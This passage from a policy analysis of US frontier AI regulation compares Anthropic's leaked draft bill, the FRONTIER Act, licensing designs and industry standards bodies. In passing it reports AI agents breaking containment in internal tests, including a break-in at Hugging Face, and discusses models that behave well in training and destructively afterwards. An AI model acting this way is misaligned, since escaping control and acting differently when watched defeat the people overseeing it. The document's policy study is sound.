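Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, but they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. In June, Anthropic had suggested exploring licences, published ratings and random assignment for evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. More unusually, Hashim writes, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic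 risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is under existing law.

His conclusion is plausible because eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to the Substack writer thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nobody knows whether they will get one. The provision that Hashim and Calvin describe could end such a case before a court decides what state law allows.

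Anthropic strengthened some parts. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. Developers would also have to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Thezvi objected that the Hugging Face attack would have triggered nothing, since it neither killed 50 people nor did $1 billion in damage. That may be true of court-ordered halts, but by Cimino's account the developer would have had to report the attack.

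Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He was also open to lower harm thresholds and accepted that the bar for blocking "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, had objected that by Anthropic's own test the draft should not override any state law. Anthropic wrote in June that only a federal law at least as strong as its framework could justify preemption, and Bores thought the draft was weaker.

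The June suspension of two Anthropic models probably explains some of the draft. Export controls kept them unavailable from June 12 until July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That experience gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want a judge involved and a single agency in charge. Yet Cimino also said the new power would not replace export controls or other national security authorities. If so, the government could use export controls again as it did in June, and the ban on action by other agencies would protect Anthropic less than the reported wording suggests.

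### Is the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and said it was more than other frontier companies had offered. But he judged it significantly weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and on the emergency power to shut a model down. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reprinted his assessment.

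The two bills have more in common than people would expect from the debate over them. Both set the harm threshold at $1 billion or 50 people, let the government suspend a model only if the risk is imminent, and would largely stop other federal officials from acting on that risk. Hashim finds that they treat state frontier laws in mostly similar ways, except that the draft limits state suspensions.

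The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in when an emergency suspension takes effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce suspends the model and then defends the order at a hearing, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until Commerce persuades a judge. When the evidence is overwhelming, going to court first might delay the suspension by only a few days, since courts can act quickly in emergencies. Cimino compared the procedure to urgent cases in occupational safety. The difference would matter much more when experts disagreed, because a judge who owes Commerce no deference could decide that the danger was unproven.

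Rulemaking may matter more over time because it lets an agency add detail to a statute and change that detail later. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could update its requirements as tests improve or new dangers appear. Anthropic's draft gives Commerce almost no such power, so Congress would have to pass a new law to update the requirements. Congress has not yet passed any law on frontier AI.

Bullock added a criticism about licensing. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce license the private bodies that verify the largest developers' safeguards. If nobody licenses evaluators, he argued, they will compete by offering customers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He did prefer Anthropic's draft in one area, because its auditors would work continuously and have better access to information.

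He also offered a defence of the weaker provisions, which is that someone who takes the risks seriously might still hesitate to give broad powers to a president who dislikes a particular AI company. This is a decent reason to require a judge's approval before Commerce can act against a model. It is a weaker reason to let evaluators certify themselves, since Congress could set minimum qualifications in the law and leave officials little discretion to abuse.

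The FRONTIER Act was a compromise. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Rep. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Rep. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reported that their June discussion draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Anthropic circulated its own draft after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, when Congress was more worried about AI than it had been in June. Bullock and Hashim thought a new bill should therefore have gone further than the FRONTIER Act.

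Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. They were close to introducing it when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. If the report is accurate, Anthropic had considerable influence over the bill, but it is unclear from the report whether the company wanted a stricter or more lenient one.

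### The principles of November 30

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published what he called an early outline of possible legislation. It had five principles, as the news site Common Dreams and the Greek technology outlet Infocom describe them:

1. Developers would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the government could block those it deemed unsafe.
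3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A powerful new model would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds as capabilities grow. If a model passed certain capability limits without matching safeguards, the government could block its training or its use.

Amodei's proposal differed sharply from the October draft. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, but he now wanted testers to be licensed. The power to block would extend to training, and could be used if a model passed a capability limit without adequate safeguards. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that followed the new rules would still face ordinary lawsuits for harm they caused.

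Amodei described the waiting period as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. How much it would slow a company depends on how fast the company is already moving, because it could keep using older models during the wait. In a hypothetical case, a new model doubles the pace of research, and building its successor would take six months with its help. During a 90-day wait, the company uses the old model and completes one and a half months' worth of that work. The remaining four and a half months' work then goes at full speed, so the successor takes seven and a half months, a 25% delay. If the successor would otherwise take only two months, it would take three and a half months with the wait, a 75% delay. A fixed wait would therefore have a modest effect at first and a larger one if AI research sped up a great deal.

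Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the effect would still be too small. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The example partly supports him, since each generation would still help to build the next. According to Infocom, Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days.

Bullock called the essay "very good" but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill, which did almost none of what Amodei was now describing. He proposed that someone write the stronger bill and see whether Anthropic backs it. Cimino had given part of an answer in October, when he said that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legislative language. That could explain why the draft had no waiting period, but not why its terms on evaluators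 and preemption were weaker than those Anthropic had published in June. The essay shows what Amodei says he wants, but for now the draft is better evidence of what the company will ask lawmakers for.

Amodei still opposed stopping AI development. He argued that a pause was infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies could build it safely. Rep. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as his bill with Sen. Sanders would. The disagreement depends partly on what tests can establish. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulating model by model will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become.

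If they are right, the problem affects every proposal here that relies on evaluation, including the FRONTIER Act. It also affects a ban to some extent, because officials would still need to recognise superintelligence before a company built it, and the ban's criteria depend on capabilities that somebody has to measure. But a ban combined with a pause would need less precise tests, since work would stop while the uncertainty remained.

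The table sets the company proposals beside the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it.

| | OpenAI blueprint, June | Anthropic framework, June | Anthropic draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most capable models; no figures | Over 10^25 FLOP, and over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion yearly research spending | Frontier developers | Most advanced models | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties for larger companies |
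| Risks | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research | For blocking: biological, cyber, loss of control | Risks from training, internal use and release | Catastrophic risk: over $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Evaluator | CAISI, plus private auditors and certified assessors | At least one independent evaluator; licensing an option | Registered and self-certified | Agencies or licensed outsiders; embedded evaluators | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
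| Trigger for blocking | None | Significant catastrophic risk, or faulty or missing evaluation | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Failed safety tests, or capabilities that outrun safeguards | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who can block | Nobody but the developer | Agency or court, depending on the option | D.C. federal judge, at Commerce's request | Government | Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
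| State law | Overridden on the same risks | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Stricter state laws survive | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Liability and penalties | No blanket safe harbour; penalties unspecified | No immunity for compliance; penalties scale with revenue | State common-law liability survives | Ordinary liability survives | Fines up to $1 million per violation per day |

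### Preemption before working tests

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that it could remove state laws before the federal system meant to replace them is ready. Congress can override state law with a single clause that takes effect at once. The federal system, however, needs an agreed way to measure loss of control and progress toward recursive self-improvement, as well as an established pool of qualified auditors, and neither exists yet. CAISI would have to develop the measurements and certify the auditors, which Khan expects to take years.

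She uses cybersecurity as a precedent. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. OpenAI's term "critical safety incident" could lead to a similar dispute over its definition.

OpenAI can answer that it asked for preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That wording would avoid the gap if "in place" meant that CAISI was already testing models, but not if it meant only that Congress had passed the law. The blueprint is unclear on this, so the answer would depend on how the statute was written.

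The size of the gap also varies by duty. Khan thinks Congress could set up federal disclosure rules quickly, because developers already publish safety frameworks and California's law offers a template. Incident reporting would take longer if the definition proved contentious. The loss of state audits might matter less than it first appears, since Illinois will have to draw its auditors from the same tiny pool, but the states would lose the chance to learn from trying. None of the state laws includes CAISI's proposed tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so preemption couldn't remove them, but it could stop a state from creating its own.

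The problem would last longer under Anthropic's draft than under OpenAI's plan, where the gap closes as CAISI builds its tests. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, even after researchers had worked out good ones. The FRONTIER Act does better here because Commerce could write the missing rules, though it would still need to do so. The three-year limit in the June House draft would at least have let states regulate again if the federal system was late.

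Khan also suggests that, since there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself instead of first building a private industry of certified assessors. This would probably be faster and would avoid having companies pay the people who judge them, but it would require expert staff that CAISI lacks.

Congress could instead delay preemption of each state duty until the federal version was working, or set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, as Amodei and Trahan both proposed in November. A minimum would remove the gap altogether but give up the single national rulebook that OpenAI and much of the industry want. Cimino warned in October that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't also constrain regulation, so a federal minimum may be the hardest version to pass.

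## How would licensing of frontier models work, and would it reduce risk?

Under a licensing rule, the developer has to wait for permission, so an agency that is short of staff or unsure of its tests can hold a model back without making a case against it. Whether licensing reduces risk depends mostly on how well the agency can recognise a dangerous model and whether people who want such a model can get one elsewhere.

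### From application to appeal

*Certified Safe* (2024), which favours licensing, sets out one of the most detailed designs. It would have a federal AI agency run a process adapted from the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. Under this design, the company in the earlier example, whose model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, would have dealt with the agency long before the model existed.

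A company first reports how much computation it plans to use to train a model. It needs a licence if the total exceeds 10^26 operations. The licensing agency can also review a model that is slightly smaller or has an unusual design, because a fixed threshold is only a rough guide to danger.

Next, the company applies for permission to train. It describes the model's architecture, its training data, the planned release, and the security of the data centers. It also has to predict how capable the model will be at several points during training. The agency uses these predictions to decide which precautions the company must take, so the company has a reason to get them right. If it underestimates the model's capabilities, the agency may halt an expensive training run, and if it overestimates them, it pays for precautions it doesn't need. A board of agency officials and independent machine learning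 experts decides whether training can start.

During training, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. For the cyber model, one requirement might be that an anonymous customer cannot get it to write a working attack on hospital software, and the experiment might give skilled testers 1,000 hours to try. (Both details are invented.) The company runs the experiments after training, and the agency verifies the results. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could falsify its data, secretly use an unapproved model internally, or release a different model from the one the agency approved.

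If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a licence with conditions. These might restrict the strongest hacking functions to vetted customers and require the company to watch for misuse. The agency keeps monitoring after release, because users discover abilities that testers missed and developers keep modifying their models. If a serious problem appears, the agency can order a recall. For a model on the company's own servers, this means switching it off.

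*Certified Safe* argues that any regulator with a recall power is already a licensing authority "in all but name", since it could recall a model on the day of release. That's true of a broad recall power, but much less true of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which are temporary and require an imminent catastrophic risk.

The company also needs a way to challenge a refusal or a recall. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of US law, the government would have to clearly define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because the constitutional right to fair procedure depends on having such an interest. A company that already holds a licence would generally have a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only applied. The same analysis finds that free-speech law may protect some models or their outputs but does not rule out regulation.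 Appeals also have to be fast, because a model would be outdated if a court took a year to overturn a wrongful refusal.

### What should the licence cover?

A legislature could require a licence for the company, the training run, the release, the data center, or some combination of them. Each type of licence gives officials different information.

| Licence for | What officials examine | What they could find | What they could miss |
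|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Security, staffing, internal controls, past incidents | Poor protection against thieves or disloyal staff; careless internal use of models | A surprising ability in one model; small developers below the threshold |
| The training run | Planned computation, predicted abilities, precautions | Weak security before there is a model to steal | Abilities that nobody predicted; improvements made after training |
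| The release | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Dangerous abilities; safeguards that users can easily bypass | Theft and internal use before release |
| The data center | Customers, computing use, physical and cyber security | Large training runs by developers who never applied | What the model can do; training runs abroad |

A release licence is the type most like licences in other industries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives three reasons why it may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also test models on a small scale and use them internally, so development and deployment overlap. And a company might never release its best model, instead using it to invent products to sell.

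A release licence would not have covered the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them internally. A licence for the company or the training run could have required stronger containment, but only if the regulator had anticipated the problem.

Licences at the development stage are less common, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under restrictions. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

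A data center licence mainly supports the other kinds of licence, because it can reveal developers who have ignored them. It could also reduce model theft. *Certified Safe* suggests rating data centers by the strength of the attackers they can resist. A center that can resist only moderately skilled criminals would then not be allowed to host a model that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

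### Should regulators judge the company or the model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should focus on large AI developers, though they don't specifically propose licensing them. One reason is the falling cost of computation. Another is that AI systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities also depend on how much computing power they have while running. Two companies could therefore own equally capable models while only one has a dangerous system. An agency could keep revising its definition of a dangerous model, but they expect that to be difficult.

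They also point to risks that aren't properties of any model, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or careless handling of secret algorithms. US law often regulates companies as a whole in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

This is a good argument for deciding coverage by company and for examining how companies operate, but a weaker one against testing models. A well-run company can still train a model with an ability its staff haven't noticed, and inspecting its procedures wouldn't necessarily reveal that ability. Sanctions are also harder to use against a whole company. Refusing a release would affect only one model, but revoking a company's only licence would cut off every customer of every product, so an agency might hesitate to do that over one bad model.

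A law could combine company-based and model-based regulation by covering companies above a certain size and requiring approval only for their riskiest models or activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might apply to particular models, as long as those requirements are part of a broader system for regulating the developer.

### The 2023 arguments for and against

Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published their case two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly through theft, leaks and copying. Fines come too late to undo any of this, but a licence lets the government require precautions before the harm occurs.

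But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules appear inadequate. They said licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities, and expert staff, because otherwise regulators might write the wrong practices into law or slow safety research.

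The case for licensing is stronger in 2026 by their own criteria, but it is incomplete. Mythos provided evidence of serious cyber risk, and the summer's break-ins showed that companies could lose control of agents in their own tests. But the tests and expert staff they wanted in place before licensing are still largely missing. A government in this position could start by gathering information. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that incident reports and government-supervised outside audits would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding government capacity.

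The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They pointed out that a malicious developer can simply not apply for a licence. Governments could monitor data centers for large training runs, but as training gets cheaper they would have to watch more and more computers, which would require unprecedented international cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, cost less than $1 million to train. They thought licensing would delay the spread of any given level of capability by a few years at most.

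In their own example, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. If language models get cheaper twice as fast, it would take a little over four years. So "a few years" is plausible, but licensing could still be useful, because that might be enough time to repair vulnerable software or improve screening of synthetic DNA.

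Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer uses the same hiring tool, an applicant it rejects may have nowhere else to apply. A few companies would gain more influence over public debate and what speech is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate advanced models openly instead.

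Their two objections are in some tension, because licensing shouldn't reduce the number of competitors much if the government can't stop unlicensed developers. Both could still be right if honest startups obey the rule and criminals don't, which would be the worst outcome. This depends largely on the threshold for requiring a license. A threshold that covers only a few of the largest developers would spare startups, but their models would go unexamined.

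### The comparison with drugs

Licensing can make companies test for dangers they might otherwise miss, as the history of drug approval shows. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A basic toxicity test would have revealed the danger, but the law didn't require one. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

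The 1938 law let a company sell a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a similar deadline. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

The comparison with drug testing is most useful for dangers that a straightforward test can reveal. For example, testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws by giving it software that contains them. For rarer dangers, testing AI is quite unlike testing drugs. A clinical trial gives a reasonable estimate of how often a drug does harm because the patients in it resemble those who will later take the drug. But if one AI user in ten million would attempt a catastrophic attack, a trial with 10,000 ordinary users would have only about a 0.1% chance of including such a person. Testers therefore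 have to play the attacker themselves, and if they fail to cause harm, it may only be because they weren't skilled enough.

A drug also can't recognise that it is in a trial. *Certified Safe* says that a model could behave well during training and destructively afterwards, and that developers would need ways to detect this. It also expresses doubt that a regulator could list every requirement a safe model must meet, citing Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) on that problem.

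AI development also moves faster than drug development. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and had a model called Mythos 5 in use by June. An AI regulator that followed the FDA's timetable would approve models only after they were obsolete.

In his essay, Amodei warns that AI will produce so many drug candidates that it will "jam or overload" the existing regulatory system unless governments reform it. If AI also speeds up AI research, as he expects, an agency that licenses models could be overloaded with applications in the same way. He wants drug regulators to become faster and AI regulation to become stricter, and those aims are compatible only if the licensing agency can keep up with its applications.

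### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei prefers the FAA as a regulatory model. In both frontier AI and aircraft manufacturing, a few companies spend large sums on projects with distinct stages, so officials can examine each product at several points before the public uses it. The FAA can also act after approval, as it did in 2024 when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked the planes.

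*Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, after that count was published, but flying is still very safe. It is hard to say how much of that safety is due to certification. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation presumably contribute a great deal, and a licensing agency for AI would not automatically come with equivalents.

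The record of American flights also leaves out the 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which together killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft but left much of the detailed work to Boeing's employees. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to delegate work to developers, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

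The more basic difference is that aircraft engineers know more about how planes fail than AI researchers know about how models do. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and bend one until it breaks, and much of aviation regulation came from decades of crash investigations. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model will behave dangerously, and governments want to prevent the first catastrophe instead of learning from it. Aircraft certification also doesn't have to show that a plane is safe in the hands of a hijacker, while a review of the cyber model would be largely about customers who mean harm.

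Amodei calls the FAA the best analogy "at least at the current stage", but thinks advanced AI may eventually be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. The FAA is a good example of how to organise a licensing process, with early contact between the company and officials, approval in stages, and the power to ground a product. But it gives much less reason to expect the process would make AI as safe as flying.

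### When is a review worth the cost?

A review pays for itself, on average, if

chance the model is dangerous × chance that review catches it and prevents the harm × loss > cost of delay + cost of wrongly blocked models.

The second term on the left has two parts because the review has to identify the danger, and blocking the model has to prevent the harm. Blocking a dangerous model does little good if an attacker can get an equivalent one somewhere else.

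Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and that a dangerous model would cause $50 billion in damage. The agency recognises 60% of dangerous models, and blocking one prevents the harm 80% of the time. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8 × $50 billion, or $480 million. The review delays release by 60 days at a cost of $3 million a day, or $180 million. The agency also wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, losing $2 billion each time, for an expected cost of about $98 million. The review therefore gains about $202 million on average. The table shows how this result changes when some of the numbers change.

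| Case | Harm prevented ($ million) | Delay ($ million) | Wrongly blocked models ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 480 | 180 | 98 | +202 |
| Worse test: recognises 30% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones | 240 | 180 | 196 | −136 |
| Copies elsewhere: blocking prevents the harm only 20% of the time | 120 | 180 | 98 | −158 |
| Queue: release takes 150 days | 480 | 450 | 98 | −68 |
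| Copies elsewhere, but the loss is $500 billion | 1,200 | 180 | 98 | +922 |

Under the starting assumptions, a review is worthwhile only if the model has more than about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. That supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that licensing should cover only the riskiest activities. But the size of the possible loss matters just as much. Someone who thinks a frontier model could cause a trillion-dollar catastrophe will accept a slow and unreliable test that someone who expects ordinary hacking would reject. Much of the disagreement about licensing is about the probability of danger and the size of the loss, neither of which anyone can measure well.

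The example leaves out some effects. Companies might make their models safer because they expect a review, and a count of blocked models would not include that benefit. Approval could also make customers careless. I also treated a block as permanent, although an agency would often ask for better safeguards and then approve the model, which reduces the losses from both correct and mistaken refusals.

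#### Queues

A serious objection to licensing is that reviews create queues. If an agency can complete 10 reviews a year but receives 15 applications, the backlog grows by five a year. After three years, a new applicant waits 18 months before its review starts. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that better algorithms could let many more companies train models above the threshold, leaving the regulator with an unmanageable number of applications.

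The agency could reduce licensing delays by raising its threshold, exempting minor updates, or running its tests alongside the company's own. More staff would also help if the agency could recruit them. A deadline would cost less than hiring, but it wouldn't increase the number of models the agency can review. If a model can go on sale automatically when time runs out, the public is exposed to any risks the agency hasn't had time to find. If the agency must instead refuse the license, the company can't sell its model because the review was slow.

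#### Copies elsewhere

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make licensing more important and harder to enforce. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, no official can switch it off, so review before release is the only real chance to stop it. But if a foreign developer has already published a model with the same abilities, blocking an American one mostly inconveniences legitimate customers. A US licensing requirement could keep the foreign model off the American market, but attackers could still get it elsewhere.

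Copies of a frontier model matter less if defenders can use the time before the copies appear. Anthropic gave the Mythos preview to roughly 50 organisations in April and to about 200 by June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Early access lets defenders repair flaws before most attackers have similar tools, so some flaws will be gone even if an equivalent open-weight model arrives six months later. A six-month delay probably helps less against biological weapons, because governments can't develop and distribute vaccines or install air filters as quickly as companies can patch software.

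### What governments already do

#### Voluntary review in the United States

Executive Order 14409 includes a trigger and a test, but no licensing decision. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers but keeps the benchmarking process classified. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on the benchmark, but also harder for them or anyone else to check whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help make a pathogen would not make a model qualify.

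The drafts of the order show how sensitive the government was to delay. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft allowed the government 90 days of voluntary access, and the final order allowed up to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" because companies could run the review alongside their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). In the worked example, 90 days of extra delay would cost $270 million, while a parallel review might cost almost nothing. However, the shorter period gives testers less time to find problems.

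The order also lets officials help choose which "trusted partners" get early access, but it contains no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the administration could use this discretion against companies it is in conflict with. He had some reason to worry, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court. A licensing law would give officials even more power over companies, so the need for published criteria would be greater.

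#### The June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came much closer to licensing. The export-control directive, which Anthropic received on June 12, applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive did not detail the national security concern. According to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it called the directive a misunderstanding.

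On June 26, the government agreed to let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter dropped the export licence requirement and listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. The company would look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. These commitments resemble licence conditions, but Anthropic agreed to them in a negotiation while its best products were offline.

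The episode shows that the US government can stop a hosted model within hours and review it within three weeks, at least when dealing with one company at a time. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no deadline for a decision, and the order cut off Americans too, though it was aimed at foreigners. Such an order would also have done little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

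The government also asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limit access to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". A country can evidently have something like licensing without a licensing law, but companies then have fewer protections than a good law would give them.

#### The European Union and China

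The European Union can seek the recall of an AI model without requiring a licence to release one. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such a request with fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models itself. Developers don't have to wait for approval, but a dangerous model could be on sale for some time before the Commission finds the problem. The power also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, which partly addresses the problem of copies elsewhere.

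China comes closest to routine licensing. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This is formally a filing requirement, but providers generally wait for regulators to accept the filing before launching. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so a government can process hundreds of applications.

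That is weaker evidence for licensing frontier models than it might seem. The Chinese review mostly covers content, such as whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, which officials can check by asking it questions. Finding out whether a model could escape its developer's control is much harder. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so China's system, like any release licence, would not have covered agents in an internal test.

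## Can industry-run bodies and paid evaluators be independent?

A government that can't hire enough experts to test frontier models could let the industry pay for the testing. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body for this purpose in July 2026. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight. Most proposals for outside audits also have the developer hire its own auditor, so under either arrangement companies would pay whoever evaluates them.

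Other industries have tried both industry-run bodies and paid evaluators. These arrangements have worked best where a public regulator could punish companies that ignored the findings and where the company under review didn't control its reviewer's income. Few of the AI proposals meet both conditions.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means the industry it regulates funds it.

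The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, including foreign and open-weight models. Developers would share these models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, with help from federal agencies and the US National Labs. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew serious enough.

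Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. In the essay, he wanted independent experts on the board but didn't say how many. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, describes a board with an independent majority and seats for industry, government and open-source representatives. He hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

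The move from voluntary to compulsory testing is the least developed part of the plan. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to the test. Developers would therefore have the most influence over the tests during the trial period, when the results would show whether the tests should become compulsory. A developer that disliked compulsory testing could keep arguing that the tests weren't ready.

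The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site. OpenAI's blueprint from the previous month had left every release decision to the developer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) therefore overstated the agreement when it concluded that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted bodies that could limit access to models they considered too dangerous.

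Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted that a voluntary scheme would achieve much. TechCentral quotes him: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He pointed to the international bodies that set standards for banks and for fighting money laundering, which worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them.

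### Why brokers obey FINRA

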